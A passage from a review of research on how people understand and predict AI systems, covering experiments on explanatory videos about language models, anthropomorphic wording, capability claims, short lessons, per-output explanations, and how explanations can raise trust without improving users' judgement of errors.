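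Projection is less safe for someone who repeatedly gives a model the same sort of easy task. Kelly and colleagues grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and calculated how often a model would answer all four correctly on four attempts each. The top five models averaged 85.8 per cent. If each attempt had an independent 97 per cent chance of success, a model would get all 16 right only about 61 per cent of the time. The errors must therefore cluster on particular questions, so a user could in principle learn to predict them.

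Users could not find these clusters by considering what people find hard, because nearly all the questions are easy for people. The kind of input is more informative. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73 per cent of all wrong answers, while 58 per cent of the questions included a picture. The models were therefore roughly twice as likely to answer a question wrongly if it included a picture. Users could learn this from a record of errors, or from an explanation of how models process images if it led them to the same prediction.

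## Describing a language model as a machine, a tool or a companion

The experiments on projection changed what people saw an AI do or, in the "black box" condition, how it looked, but none explained how the AI worked. Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, showed people short explanatory videos about language models and later measured how much they relied on a language model. The three videos loosely follow Dennett's three stances.

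Each video lasted less than five minutes. All three had similar introductions and conclusions and a passage on how models learn from huge amounts of text, but each had its own main part:

- The machine video covered how a model produces text. It predicts one word at a time, using a mechanism called attention to pick up clues from the words so far, and then chooses one of the most probable words. After "My favorite summer activity is going to the...", it might choose "beach", "waterpark" or "mountains".
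- The tool video covered uses such as summarising text and practising for interviews, with tips on writing clearer requests.
- The companion video presented models as social partners. The narrator claimed that talking to one is "like talking to a close friend who truly cares about you".

The machine video gives a causal explanation, which is mostly mechanistic but briefly covers training. The tool video gives a purpose-based explanation, because it describes what models are for. The companion video is harder to classify, because a companion is a social role. Its narrator credits models with empathy and understanding but never uses these traits to explain a wrong answer, as an intentional explanation would. If the companion video doesn't change how people use a model, that is weak evidence about intentional explanations.

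None of the videos warned that models give false answers, so the machine video tests the bare explanation "it predicts the next word".

### What people believed after the videos

In November 2024, 470 American adults with little knowledge of AI watched either one of the videos or no video. They then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions and feeling tired.

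The companion group rated models' mental capacities at 2.76 on average, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. Their ratings were higher for cognitive capacities (5.00 against 4.47) and for those the researchers called emotional, which included having intentions (2.15 against 1.62). Everyone agreed that models do not get tired or hungry. The machine and tool videos had no detectable effect on these ratings, so there was no evidence that learning about next-word prediction made people think models have less of a mind.

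The machine and tool videos made people more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted. Their average rating was 4.70 out of 7 without a video, 5.15 after the machine video and 5.39 after the tool video. The tool video contained practical advice, which could explain the rise, but the machine video contained none. People who had watched any video were also more confident in their ratings of models' mental capacities (4.95 against 4.47), though nobody checked whether that confidence was justified. This may be another case of people overestimating how well they understand a device.

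Participants trusted models' results more after the tool video (4.77) than after the companion video (4.31), with the other two groups in between. People can evidently see a model as having more of a mind without trusting its answers more.

### Answering questions with Theta

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment using a task that Kim and colleagues had published earlier that year. It had 604 new participants and the same four conditions. Each person answered eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether anyone can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. Each question came with a paragraph from "Theta", a fictitious assistant whose replies the researchers had prepared using GPT-4o.

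Each participant saw eight of Theta's answers: two right and consistent, two right and contradictory, two wrong and consistent, and two wrong and contradictory. In one contradictory reply, Theta answered that diving at Port Royal is possible, added that the government had completely banned it, and then described the tour companies that take divers there.

The researchers measured reliance as the share of questions on which a person's final answer matched Theta's. Reliance was 76 per cent without a video, 75 per cent after the machine video, 74 per cent after the tool video and 77 per cent after the companion video. Differences this small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49).

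The machine group did differ in one respect, which is how strongly it reacted to contradictions.

| Share of answers matching Theta's | All four groups | Machine group |
|---|---|---|
| When Theta's reply was consistent | 85% | 87% |
| When Theta's reply contradicted itself | 62% | 57% |
| Overall | 75% | 75% |

Since the first column includes the machine group, the other three groups must have agreed with about 64 per cent of the contradictory replies. A contradiction therefore cut agreement by about 30 percentage points in the machine group and about 20 in the others. This difference was statistically significant in a test the researchers had planned (p = 0.012). One plausible reason is that people find it easier to imagine a word predictor contradicting itself than a knowledgeable friend doing so.

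This extra caution probably did not help people answer correctly. Theta's right answers contained contradictions as often as its wrong ones, so people could not use a contradiction to tell whether an answer was wrong. If the machine video made people reject 7 per cent more of the contradictory replies, whether right or wrong, they would lose as many correct answers as they gained. Chen and colleagues do not report accuracy for each video. Across all groups, people chose the correct answer about 45 per cent of the time, whether or not the reply contained a contradiction.

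People agreed with Theta on 80 per cent of the questions it got wrong and 71 per cent of those it got right, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). If disagreeing with Theta counts as predicting that it is wrong, d′ was slightly below zero, which is worse than chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that people started with mistaken beliefs about the topics. Many of the questions have surprising answers, so the wrong answer would often have seemed more plausible. For example, more people have been to the bottom of the Mariana Trench than to the surface of the moon. People may be better at telling when Theta is wrong on ordinary questions.

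Outside the experiment, a contradiction is more useful, because at least one of the conflicting statements must be false. The machine video may be worth showing for that reason alone. But it would not protect a user from an invented dissertation title, which usually comes in a consistent reply. The machine group accepted 87 per cent of Theta's consistent replies, half of which were wrong. Participants also saw each reply before deciding, so the experiment measured how they reacted to a visible warning sign, not whether they could predict which questions Theta would get wrong.

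The similar levels of agreement across videos do not rule out small effects, because the margin of error for each group was about five percentage points either way. People who rated models' cognitive capacities one point higher had about 18 per cent higher odds of agreeing with Theta. In the first experiment, the companion video raised these ratings by about half a point. Even if higher ratings caused the extra agreement, that rise would increase agreement by only one or two percentage points, which is about what the companion group showed.

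### When only the wording changes

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether human-sounding language misleads readers by itself, as critics of AI journalism often argue. They recruited 815 Americans, most of whom read seven or eight pages of published articles about either language models or recommendation systems. The researchers had edited the articles into two versions with the same content. One version said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

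Participants answered questions before and after reading, on topics such as who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it and whether it will replace doctors and teachers. When the researchers combined the data for both technologies, the evidence favoured no effect of wording on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect and the absence of one, and can therefore provide evidence that an effect is absent.

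A separate group of 97 people read articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, they saw AI's effect on society as much less positive and had less confidence in safety testing, so one reading session was enough to change some opinions when the articles made a strong case.

An earlier experiment found much the same for trust. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) asked 954 people, mostly from South Africa and the UK, to choose between pairs of invented products, one described in human terms and the other plainly. When asked which they would trust for their own use, people chose the product described in human terms 51 per cent of the time, which is no more than chance would explain. Some products were exceptions. For instance, human terms made people more likely to choose the recommendation systems and personal assistants, but less likely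 to choose a legal product called Judy.

Plain wording also caused some misunderstandings. One participant thought that a product "powered by automatic pattern matching" was not AI and trusted it more for that reason. Another chose a legal product because "this one doesn't use neural networks so it's most likely to be more accurate". These are individual comments, but they show how a description meant to be more accurate can lead users to false predictions about errors.

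The main reason the companion video changed beliefs and human-sounding wording did not is probably that the video made new claims. Its narrator called language models "social and intelligent beings", whereas Hou and colleagues deliberately kept the content of their articles the same. Their catastrophic-risk articles did make new claims, as the video did.

The two studies also asked different questions, and a video about empathy and understanding is more directly relevant to whether models have mental capacities than to whether they will replace teachers. Participants might have repeated what they had heard, and the instructions may have encouraged this by telling them to base their ratings partly on what they had just learned from the video. However, the effect remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities that the video had mentioned. The companion video also showed the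 model as a robot, while the other two showed it as a box. The choice of questions, the instructions and the robot image make the change in belief less impressive, and it was already small, at about a third of a point on a seven-point scale.

There is some evidence that a description can change how much people rely on an AI when it gives them a reason to hold back. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), people relied less on an AI for writing after learning about values it might have. Describing an AI's values is closer to an intentional description than the companion video was, because values are reasons for acting. But people can use less of an AI's text without getting better at spotting its mistakes.

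### Claims about ability made before use

Users also hear claims about how good a model is. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested how long the effect of such claims lasts. Each of the 162 participants used one of six models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Before starting, they saw a page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third of them saw an accurate page, a third saw a page for a better model than the one they would use, and the rest saw a page for a worse one.

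People who expected the better model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 before using it, compared with 4.79 for those who expected the worse one. They then used the model to recreate an image, write a message to a potential employer and invent funny acronyms. Their ratings moved towards the model's real ability, but the gap did not fully close.

The quality of the finished work depended on which model people had actually used, and the description had no significant effect on it. Ratings of the model rose or fell mainly according to whether it had met people's expectations and whether they had become more confident in working with it, and did not change in line with the quality of the work. Someone's opinion of a model after an hour's use may therefore be a poor guide to whether they know what it can do.

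The description may also have affected how much people relied on the model. In the acronym task, people who had seen the flattering page submitted answers about twice as close to the model's wording as those of people who had seen the unflattering one. The description may not explain all of this difference. The researchers could not oversell the best models or undersell the worst, so people with the flattering page had weaker models on average.

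The pages in this experiment gave information about performance, and two-thirds of participants received false information. The results show that people take such information seriously. The experiment did not test whether an accurate record helps people predict particular failures, because the scores covered broad abilities and nobody had to make such predictions.

### Short lessons on how language models work

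A lesson can cover what the videos left out, such as why models make mistakes and how to check their answers. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied a two-hour workshop at a French school. Pupils aged 13 to 15 learned how language models generate text, why their answers can be wrong and why a fluent answer still needs checking. They also did exercises in which they predicted whether a prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

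Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and the pupils decided whether to use it. They did not know that half of the prompts left out important information and so tended to produce poor answers. Their choice was close to a failure prediction, because they had to judge each prompt before seeing the chatbot's answer.

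| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 52% | 67% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74% | 79% |
| Discrimination between prompts, d′ | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59% | 28% |
| Average final mark, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop group accepted significantly fewer poor prompts, and the small difference for good prompts could be chance. But the difference in sensitivity (d′) was not significant either (p = 0.15), so the pupils may have become stricter about prompts in general. They improved most clearly after seeing an answer. They were much more likely to ask a follow-up question when they had used a poor prompt, and their judgements of whether an answer was correct followed the quality of the prompt more closely.

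This is the most encouraging result so far for teaching people how models work, but it is not strong evidence that the explanation itself helped. The practice sessions taught pupils to predict and check answers, which alone could have produced the whole effect. The school also assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. Clerc and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru in which a short lesson on AI did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect recommendations from ChatGPT.

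Another experiment helps separate the effect of learning about training from the effect of a general warning about AI. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people role-played a language model going through training, while 133 others had a different lesson. The role-play group rated their knowledge of AI higher afterwards (55.2 against 51.4). Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 after the role-play and from 4.91 to 4.54 after the other lesson. The paper suggests that trust fell because both lessons covered the limitations of AI. If so, learning about training added little to the effect of hearing about those limitations. The study was about resisting persuasion, so it does not show whether either group got better at finding errors.

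Teachers could also skip the explanation and tell people which kinds of question a model gets wrong. Earlier attempts had disappointing results. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) investigated why, and found that the models did have patterns of failure worth teaching. It also reports that teaching these patterns helped on a task where the combined accuracy of people and AI had shown no benefit. There was a similar difficulty with Theta, where a single figure for agreement hid how the machine group had responded to contradictions.

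## Explaining single outputs and what users can then predict

The videos and lessons covered language models in general. A system can also explain each of its actions, like a car that announces an obstacle before it brakes. This might alert the user to a problem with the current output, or teach a pattern that helps with later ones. Researchers can test whether it does either only by asking people for predictions, but some have asked for opinions instead.

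### Why the car stopped

For *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) showed 54 people short animations of traffic seen from above. In one of the 14 scenarios, a blue car turns right and stops for two pedestrians at a crossing. Each participant watched seven scenarios and, for each one, wrote four short texts on what the car did, why it did this rather than something else to reach its goal, what in the scene influenced it, and what would have had to change for it to act differently.

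The researchers set aside the plain descriptions and asked another 382 people to rate the remaining explanations on five-point scales. The raters judged how far each explanation concerned the car's goals, desires or intentions, whether it was satisfying, complete and detailed enough, and whether it let them tell when to trust the car. Explanations that seemed to be more about goals got higher ratings for quality and on the trust question, and no other feature predicted either rating as well. One of the best-rated explanations was that the car had acted to obey traffic laws and keep the pedestrians safe. Whether the writer had read about a "self-driving car" or just a "car" made no difference, so people seem as ready to explain a machine's behaviour by its purposes as they are a human driver's.

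The link between purpose and quality may partly reflect that the same people rated both, since someone who liked an explanation may have given it high marks on everything. Comparing the writing tasks avoids this problem, and the differences between them were small. Explanations written about the car's goal scored slightly higher for quality than those about what would have changed its behaviour, but explanations of what had influenced the car did just as well. The goal-based texts' advantage on the trust question could be due to chance. The writers also mixed kinds of explanation, and 73 per cent of the rated texts contained at least two.

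Gyevnar and colleagues call the texts about influences "mechanistic", but these mostly cite things like pedestrians and road markings rather than anything inside the car. The study therefore does not compare explanations of the car's purposes with explanations of its workings. Nobody in the study had to predict what the car would do, either. The question about trust measured only whether raters felt able to judge when to trust the car, and they could have been wrong. A passenger who knows that a car's goal is to protect pedestrians cannot tell from this alone whether it will detect one at night.

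Counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the car's behaviour, got the lowest ratings for quality but may be more useful for prediction. Gyevnar and colleagues report that in earlier research on very simple systems, these explanations improved people's predictions more than causal ones did. They describe an experiment by Celar and Byrne in which a program decided whether drivers were over the alcohol limit. Users who hear that a driver would have been under the limit after three units learn about a second case with the opposite result, which they would not learn from hearing that five units put the driver over. Giving users such a case is much harder for a car in traffic, where no single number decides what happens.

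In an earlier experiment, *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) measured both the driving and the opinions of 64 students in a simulated car that braked automatically for hazards such as debris or a jaywalker. About a second before it braked, one group heard "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard both in one sentence, and the rest heard nothing.

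Drivers who heard only that the car was braking ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who also heard about the obstacle. Hearing about the obstacle made no difference without the braking message. The researchers looked at six measures of driving, including collisions and missed stop signs, and found a significant effect only for running over the road edge, so the result needs repeating. Drivers accepted the system more when they heard about the obstacle, but they felt worst when they heard both messages, even though that group ran over the road edge least often.

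Koo and colleagues call "Obstacle ahead" a "why" message. It gives the reason for braking but isn't quite a purpose, because it reports what triggered the braking and leaves the driver to work out the aim. A purpose-based message would be "The car is braking to avoid a collision". "Obstacle ahead" is also a weak causal explanation of the system, because it leaves out how the car detects obstacles. The "how" message, "Car is braking", only describes the action. In effect, the experiment compared information about the road with information about the car, and a driver can use the former without any mental model of the car. The students made no predictions, and the messages would have been a poor basis for them, because hearing about obstacles the car has detected teaches a driver little about which ones it will miss.

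### Feeling able to predict a system

Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, did ask for predictions and compared them with how predictable the system felt. The system was a simple program that decides whether a sentence is positive or negative. It looks up a score for each word and calls the sentence positive if the scores add up to more than zero. This method handles contractions and negation badly, which leads to regular mistakes. For example, the program correctly judged "I do not like it!" to be negative but called "Wasn't good..." positive.

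They chose such a simple system so that its explanations would be faithful, meaning that they reflect what the program computed. This is hard to guarantee with a language model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without being faithful, and may then hide how a model fails.

The 200 participants saw 20 invented restaurant reviews with the program's verdicts, half of which were wrong. Some saw no explanation, some saw a heatmap that coloured the words by how much they had mattered, and some saw the same information as a bar chart. Half of each group could also test the program on their own sentences. Two further groups, who had no explanations, saw versions of the program with random noise in the word scores. Everyone then predicted the program's verdict on new sentences, such as "I expected it to be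 better," and rated how predictable the program was by agreeing or disagreeing with six statements, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give."

| Change | How predictable the system felt | Correct predictions | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap instead of bar chart | Higher | No detectable difference | Lower |
| Random noise added | No detectable difference | Lower | No detectable difference |

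The heatmap and the bar chart gave the same information, so the layout alone changed how predictable the system felt to users. The researchers could not tell whether the heatmaps had raised this feeling or the bar charts had lowered it. They found no evidence that either display helped people predict better than having no explanation.

Noise was bound to make predictions worse, because nobody can foresee a random verdict. More surprisingly, people did not seem to notice, although two of the reviews appeared twice so that they could check whether the program was consistent. Schuff and colleagues suggest that participants relied on their own reading of the sentences, a kind of human projection that made the program seem familiar. In a separate study, the researchers had used coloured shapes that a fictional system sorted into classes A and B. People had no opinion of their own about the right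 class for an orange triangle, and how predictable they felt the system was did vary with how predictable it actually was.

Participants' feeling that they could predict the program was almost unrelated to the accuracy of their predictions, with a correlation of 0.05. In a statistical model that also accounted for trust and other factors, participants who found the program more predictable made somewhat better predictions, and those who trusted it more made worse ones. The program had got half of the example reviews wrong, so participants who still trusted it may not have been paying much attention, and that, rather than trust itself, could explain their errors. Participants who took longer over their predictions did better.

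The task was to predict the program's verdict, which here is close to predicting a failure. Most readers know that "Wasn't good..." is a complaint, so anyone who expects the verdict "positive" expects a mistake. But an overall score for correct predictions does not show whether people did better on the sentences the program got wrong.

Explanations of this sort may still be useful. Each group had only 25 people, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. The displays also showed how much each word had mattered but not whether it had counted as positive or negative. Someone who saw "good" highlighted in "Wasn't good..." had to work out from the verdict that the word had raised the total.

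### Showing users a model's activations

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) tried to show people how a chatbot would behave before they talked to it. They asked 80 people to write instructions for a chatbot, run on the small language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, that would support someone through difficult times. About half of the participants then saw a circular chart of how strongly their instructions had brought out traits such as empathy, honesty and sycophancy (the tendency to flatter and agree).

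The chart relied on the model's activations, which are the numbers that pass through the network as it works. To measure empathy, for instance, the researchers had the model answer questions under instructions to be compassionate and under instructions to be detached. They averaged the activations for each kind of answer and subtracted the detached average from the compassionate one. The result, *b*, is a direction in the space of possible activations. The score for a user's instructions is how far the activations at their last word, *a*, extend in that direction:

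score = (a · b) / ‖b‖

The researchers then rescaled the scores so that users could compare one trait with another.

All the participants predicted the traits of their own chatbots before any chart appeared. Their predictions differed significantly from the scores for 11 of the 15 analysable traits. They expected too much empathy, encouragement and honesty, and too little sycophancy. These errors are a reason to give users some help, but they are not evidence that the chart helps, because the participants had not yet seen it.

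Converting the predictions to the scale of the scores may also have made people look worse at predicting than they were, since the researchers acknowledge that it may have made the predictions look more extreme. Chatbots still tended to score higher on a trait when people expected more of it, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy, so the predictions were informative even though they were poorly calibrated. The researchers compared the predictions with these scores rather than with what the chatbots went on to write. For the tendency to invent facts, the scores were only weakly related to how strongly a set of test instructions called for it.

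Karny and colleagues conclude that the chart increased trust, but the evidence for this is weak. After ten minutes of conversation, people who had seen the chart rated their trust in the chatbot at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13 among those who had not (p = 0.042). However, they had already trusted their chatbots slightly more before seeing it, and trust changed by similar amounts in the two groups (p = 0.44).

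There is no evidence that the chart improved prediction. Afterwards, both groups felt about equally able to foresee unintended behaviour, but participants did not predict the traits a second time, which would have tested this directly. Those who had seen the chart rated its helpfulness 5.98 out of 7. One of them had explicitly asked for honesty, noticed that the chart gave it little weight, and then received false information from the chatbot. A display like this should give such warnings, but one case cannot show how often it does.

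### Finding where a model goes wrong

A more practical test is whether people can learn which cases a model handles badly. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, using a model that predicts hourly bike rentals from the weather, season and time of day. ("XAI" means explainable AI.) They deliberately trained the model on too little data so that it made visible mistakes, such as predicting more rentals in strong wind.

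All 42 participants saw graphs of how each factor raised or lowered the model's prediction. Some could ask a chatbot about the graphs, while the rest had a fixed set of questions and answers. Both groups practised on 16 cases with feedback and then predicted rentals for new cases without feedback or assistance. Finally, they answered eight questions, each with six options, about where the model went badly wrong.

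People who had used the chatbot identified the weak region 34 per cent of the time, and the others did so 31 per cent of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Guessing would have given 17 per cent. Participants' own predictions were off by 99 bikes on average, and the model's by 121. Participants had evidently learned something about the model's errors, although they still missed about two-thirds of the weak regions.

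Users who know where a model is weak know which future cases to doubt. But the experiment cannot show that the graphs helped, because everyone had them. People might have learned as much from feedback on 16 cases, and the researchers plan a larger study to separate the two effects. Common sense probably helped too, since most people can see that something is wrong with a model that predicts more cyclists in a gale, but users have no similar intuition about which obscure dissertation titles a chatbot will get wrong.

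The clearest sign that explaining single outputs can improve failure prediction comes from a study of an older system that answered questions about pictures. In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020) showed 90 people a picture and a question, such as "What are the girls skating inside of?", and asked them to predict whether the system would answer correctly. Participants then saw the system's answer and the right one. Fifteen people had no explanations. The other 75, in five groups, saw explanations before predicting, such as a heatmap of the parts of the picture that the system had relied on most.

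People predicted more accurately with explanations. The improvement was significant when the system was wrong (p < 0.0001) and just short of significance when it was right (p = 0.061). People caught more failures without doubting more correct answers, so their discrimination, in the signal detection sense, improved. Greater wariness alone would have made them doubt more correct answers too.

A likely reason is that this kind of explanation can expose a particular mistake as it happens. If the heatmap highlights the sky when the question is about what the girls are skating in, a user can expect a wrong answer without understanding how the system works. But this helps only with that question. The groups alternated between five questions with explanations and five without, and Alipour and colleagues report progress mainly in the blocks with explanations, so it is less clear that people learned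 a pattern they could use without them.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. The analysis compared more than 10,000 predictions, but these came from only 90 people, and predictions by the same person are not independent. People without explanations also got more practice, answering about 275 questions each in their hour, while people with explanations answered about 85. The extra practice should have given the group without explanations an advantage, unless they were rushing.

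People's ratings of the explanations were a poor guide to their value. Those who found an explanation more helpful predicted better when the system was right but worse when it was wrong. This would happen if an explanation that seemed helpful simply made people expect a correct answer. Schuff and colleagues cite a related finding in image classification, where people who saw implausible explanations underestimated the system's accuracy compared with people who saw plausible ones. The group that saw every type of explanation at once did no better than the rest, and some of its members said that there was too much to take in or that the explanations conflicted.

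None of these prediction experiments included a purpose-based explanation. The driving study did, but it collected only ratings, and helpfulness ratings were misleading about the picture system in exactly the cases where it failed. So people's liking for purpose-based explanations is no reason to expect that these explanations will improve their predictions.

### When people want an explanation

The kind of explanation users want, if any, also depends on whether the system has surprised them. In *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, Riveiro and Thill (2022) showed people scenarios in which a program classified texts, and asked them what sort of explanation they would like. When the output matched their expectations, most wanted no explanation, and the others wanted a factual one, which cites the input features that led to the output.

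When the output was unexpected, people wanted different explanations and agreed less about which ones. People who answered in their own words slightly favoured a mechanistic explanation, but those who chose from a list agreed less, so the preference for mechanisms depends partly on how researchers ask. The study recorded which explanations people wanted but did not test whether getting them helped people predict the program.

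If people want explanations because something surprised them, they will seldom ask for one when a failure looks normal. An invented dissertation title, for example, looks like the kind of answer the user expected. A chatbot that explained its answers only on request would therefore mostly explain mistakes its users had already noticed.

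## When explanations raise trust without improving judgement

Explaining a mistake that users have already noticed can restore their trust in a system, whether or not the system deserves it. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain, with advice from an automated aid. They trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the researchers had told them why it might err. Students who knew the reason trusted and relied on the aid more, "even when the trust was unwarranted".

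### The soldier and the tree

*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research on explainable AI, summarises the design of the three experiments, which involved 219 students. Students viewed 200 slides and decided whether each showed a soldier. The aid, a simulated "contrast detector", gave its own verdict on each slide, which some students saw only after deciding for themselves. In the second experiment, the aid made either half or twice as many errors as students had made in the first, and a bar graph showed a running count. In the third, students saw the aid's overall record after 100 slides.

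The instructions already described how the detector worked and warned that it was not always accurate, but students still lost trust once they saw errors. Giving them a more specific reason prevented this loss. They were told that because "shading from a tree" sometimes takes "human-like forms, mistakes can be made".

Whether the extra trust helps depends on how accurate the aid is compared with the user. Suppose a student would make 20 mistakes working alone, while one aid would make 10 and another 40. If she copied every answer, she would make 10 fewer mistakes with the first aid and 20 more with the second. An explanation that makes her more willing to follow either aid would therefore help her with the first but harm her with the second.

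The explanation about trees is causal, and it could have helped students judge the aid's reports as well as reassuring them. It describes false alarms, so a student could have looked for a shaded tree whenever the aid reported a soldier. The published findings cover overall trust and reliance, so they do not show whether anyone did this. The researchers did not try a purpose-based explanation, such as "The aid is designed to miss as few soldiers as possible, so it sometimes reports one that isn't there." That would also have given students a reason to doubt reports of a soldier more than reports of an empty slope.

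### Routes from explanation to unwarranted trust

One possible reason is that users see an explained error as an exception. A student who sees the aid mistake a tree for a soldier may decide that the aid is poor, but if she is told that shading caused the error, she may blame the slide instead. *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* (2023) mentions a similar result from earlier research, where unexpected behaviour damaged trust less when the system explained its decisions.

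Purpose-based and causal explanations can both raise trust without improving judgement, and how often the cited reason applies probably matters more than whether it is a purpose or a cause. Among causal explanations, tree shading affects only some slides, whereas "Developers rewarded it for guessing" describes a lasting feature of a chatbot and gives a user grounds to expect more errors. Among purpose-based explanations, "It misunderstood what you were after" excuses a single reply, whereas "It wants to please you" applies to every conversation. Unlike a causal explanation, "It was only trying to help" may also preserve a user's faith in the system's motives, even though good motives are no evidence that the next answer will be right.

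People may also take a fluent explanation as a sign of competence. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) suggest that people who don't engage closely with an explanation judge it by its fluency or by superficial signs of expertise. They cite research in which people preferred longer and more detailed explanations, and note that some may trust a system simply because it offers explanations.

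Both kinds of explanation can probably raise trust without improving judgement. Causal explanations might gain more trust because of their technical vocabulary, much as brain images made people feel that they understood a neuroscience finding. But the people who rated explanations of a self-driving car preferred those that seemed to be about its goals. The two kinds may therefore impress different readers, and nobody has established which impresses readers more.

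Third, an explanation may make a user feel that she can skip checking an answer, which takes time. The kind of explanation should matter more here, because she can check only what she can see. The claim that a chatbot wants to help fits both a true dissertation title and an invented one. A training-based explanation usually cites text and scoring rules that she has never seen. A mechanistic explanation has an advantage if it cites something in front of her, such as a tree, but she can't inspect a signal inside a neural network any more easily than a chatbot's wish to help.

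### Supporting details in a chatbot's answers

Chatbots usually offer reasons without being asked. Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer questions, such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. One participant said more explanation would make ChatGPT easier to rely on, and another trusted it less because it answered simple questions inconsistently. Participants also looked for sources, and were less likely to rely on wrong answers when the sources were helpful.

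The researchers then ran a controlled experiment with 308 people, using replies from "Theta", a fictitious assistant that Chen's team later used in its study of the videos. Each participant saw right and wrong answers, with and without a supporting explanation, and with and without links to sources.

Supporting explanations made people rely more on answers from Theta, the AI system, whether those answers were right or wrong. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers by a smaller amount and reduced reliance on wrong ones. In signal detection terms, explanations made people more willing to accept any answer, while sources helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

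People's ratings did not show which addition was helpful and which was harmful. With an explanation, sources or both, participants were more confident in their final answers, thought Theta had justified its answer better and were less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. Sources may help less in everyday use, since Kim and colleagues cite a study of AI search in which people rarely clicked on the links.

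People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when the explanation was consistent or missing. However, this finding rests on only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers. The researchers found the contradictions in material generated with real chatbots rather than planting them, so those three questions may have differed in other ways. An earlier, smaller study by Si and colleagues found the same pattern in fact-checking, which makes the finding more believable. Contradictions didn't help in the later test of the machine video, where right answers contained them just as often.

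Theta's explanations gave reasons to think an answer was correct. They did not cover why the model had produced it, so they were neither purpose-based nor causal explanations of the model's behaviour. The experiment is strong evidence that a plausible reason can make people rely more on wrong answers. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a sentence such as "The chatbot learned to guess", which doesn't support any particular answer and might well make users warier.

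### Job applicants with scores that were too low

Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, tested explanations of a system's individual outputs in a hiring experiment. They asked 218 people to rate how suitable six applicants were for a job. Participants read each CV along with a suitability score from an algorithm. Three of the scores were accurate and three were 40 per cent too low, so an applicant who deserved 80 out of 100 would have received 48. Half of the participants also saw explanations of the scores.

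The researchers expected explanations to expose the bad scores because someone who saw which evidence an algorithm used could compare it with the CV, notice a mismatch and become suspicious. They measured how far people followed the algorithm by the distance between each participant's rating and the algorithm's score. This captures partial corrections, which a choice between accepting and rejecting advice would miss. For example, a participant who gives the applicant described above a 60 has noticed that the algorithm's 48 is too low but is still 20 points short.

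Participants noticed something wrong with the inaccurate scores and moved further from them than from the accurate ones. But those who saw explanations moved less far from the inaccurate scores than those who did not. Explanations made little difference when the scores were accurate, so they mostly reduced disagreement where it was needed.

Hunsicker and colleagues also asked whether each score had violated participants' expectations. Statistically, these violations accounted for all of accuracy's effect on trust and part of its effect on how closely people followed the scores. The explanations did not make violations more common. This part of the evidence is less secure because the researchers had planned to test a different sequence of causes and changed it while writing the paper. The finding about behaviour does not depend on that sequence. All the errors also ran in the same direction,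 so people might react differently to an explanation of why a weak applicant had scored well.

Explanations can improve people's decisions without helping them tell when the AI is wrong. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, discuss an experiment by Lai and Tan on detecting deception, in which the AI was right 87 per cent of the time and people working alone were right 51 per cent. People made better decisions when they saw explanations, but they also became more willing to accept the AI's verdict, whether it was right or wrong.

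### When explanations reduce over-reliance

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argued that people choose, not always consciously, whether to engage with a task or leave it to the AI, so they are not bound to accept wrong advice. Engaging means either doing the task alone or checking the AI's answer. In their account, people weigh the effort this takes against the benefit of getting the answer right, so an explanation should reduce over-reliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the task.

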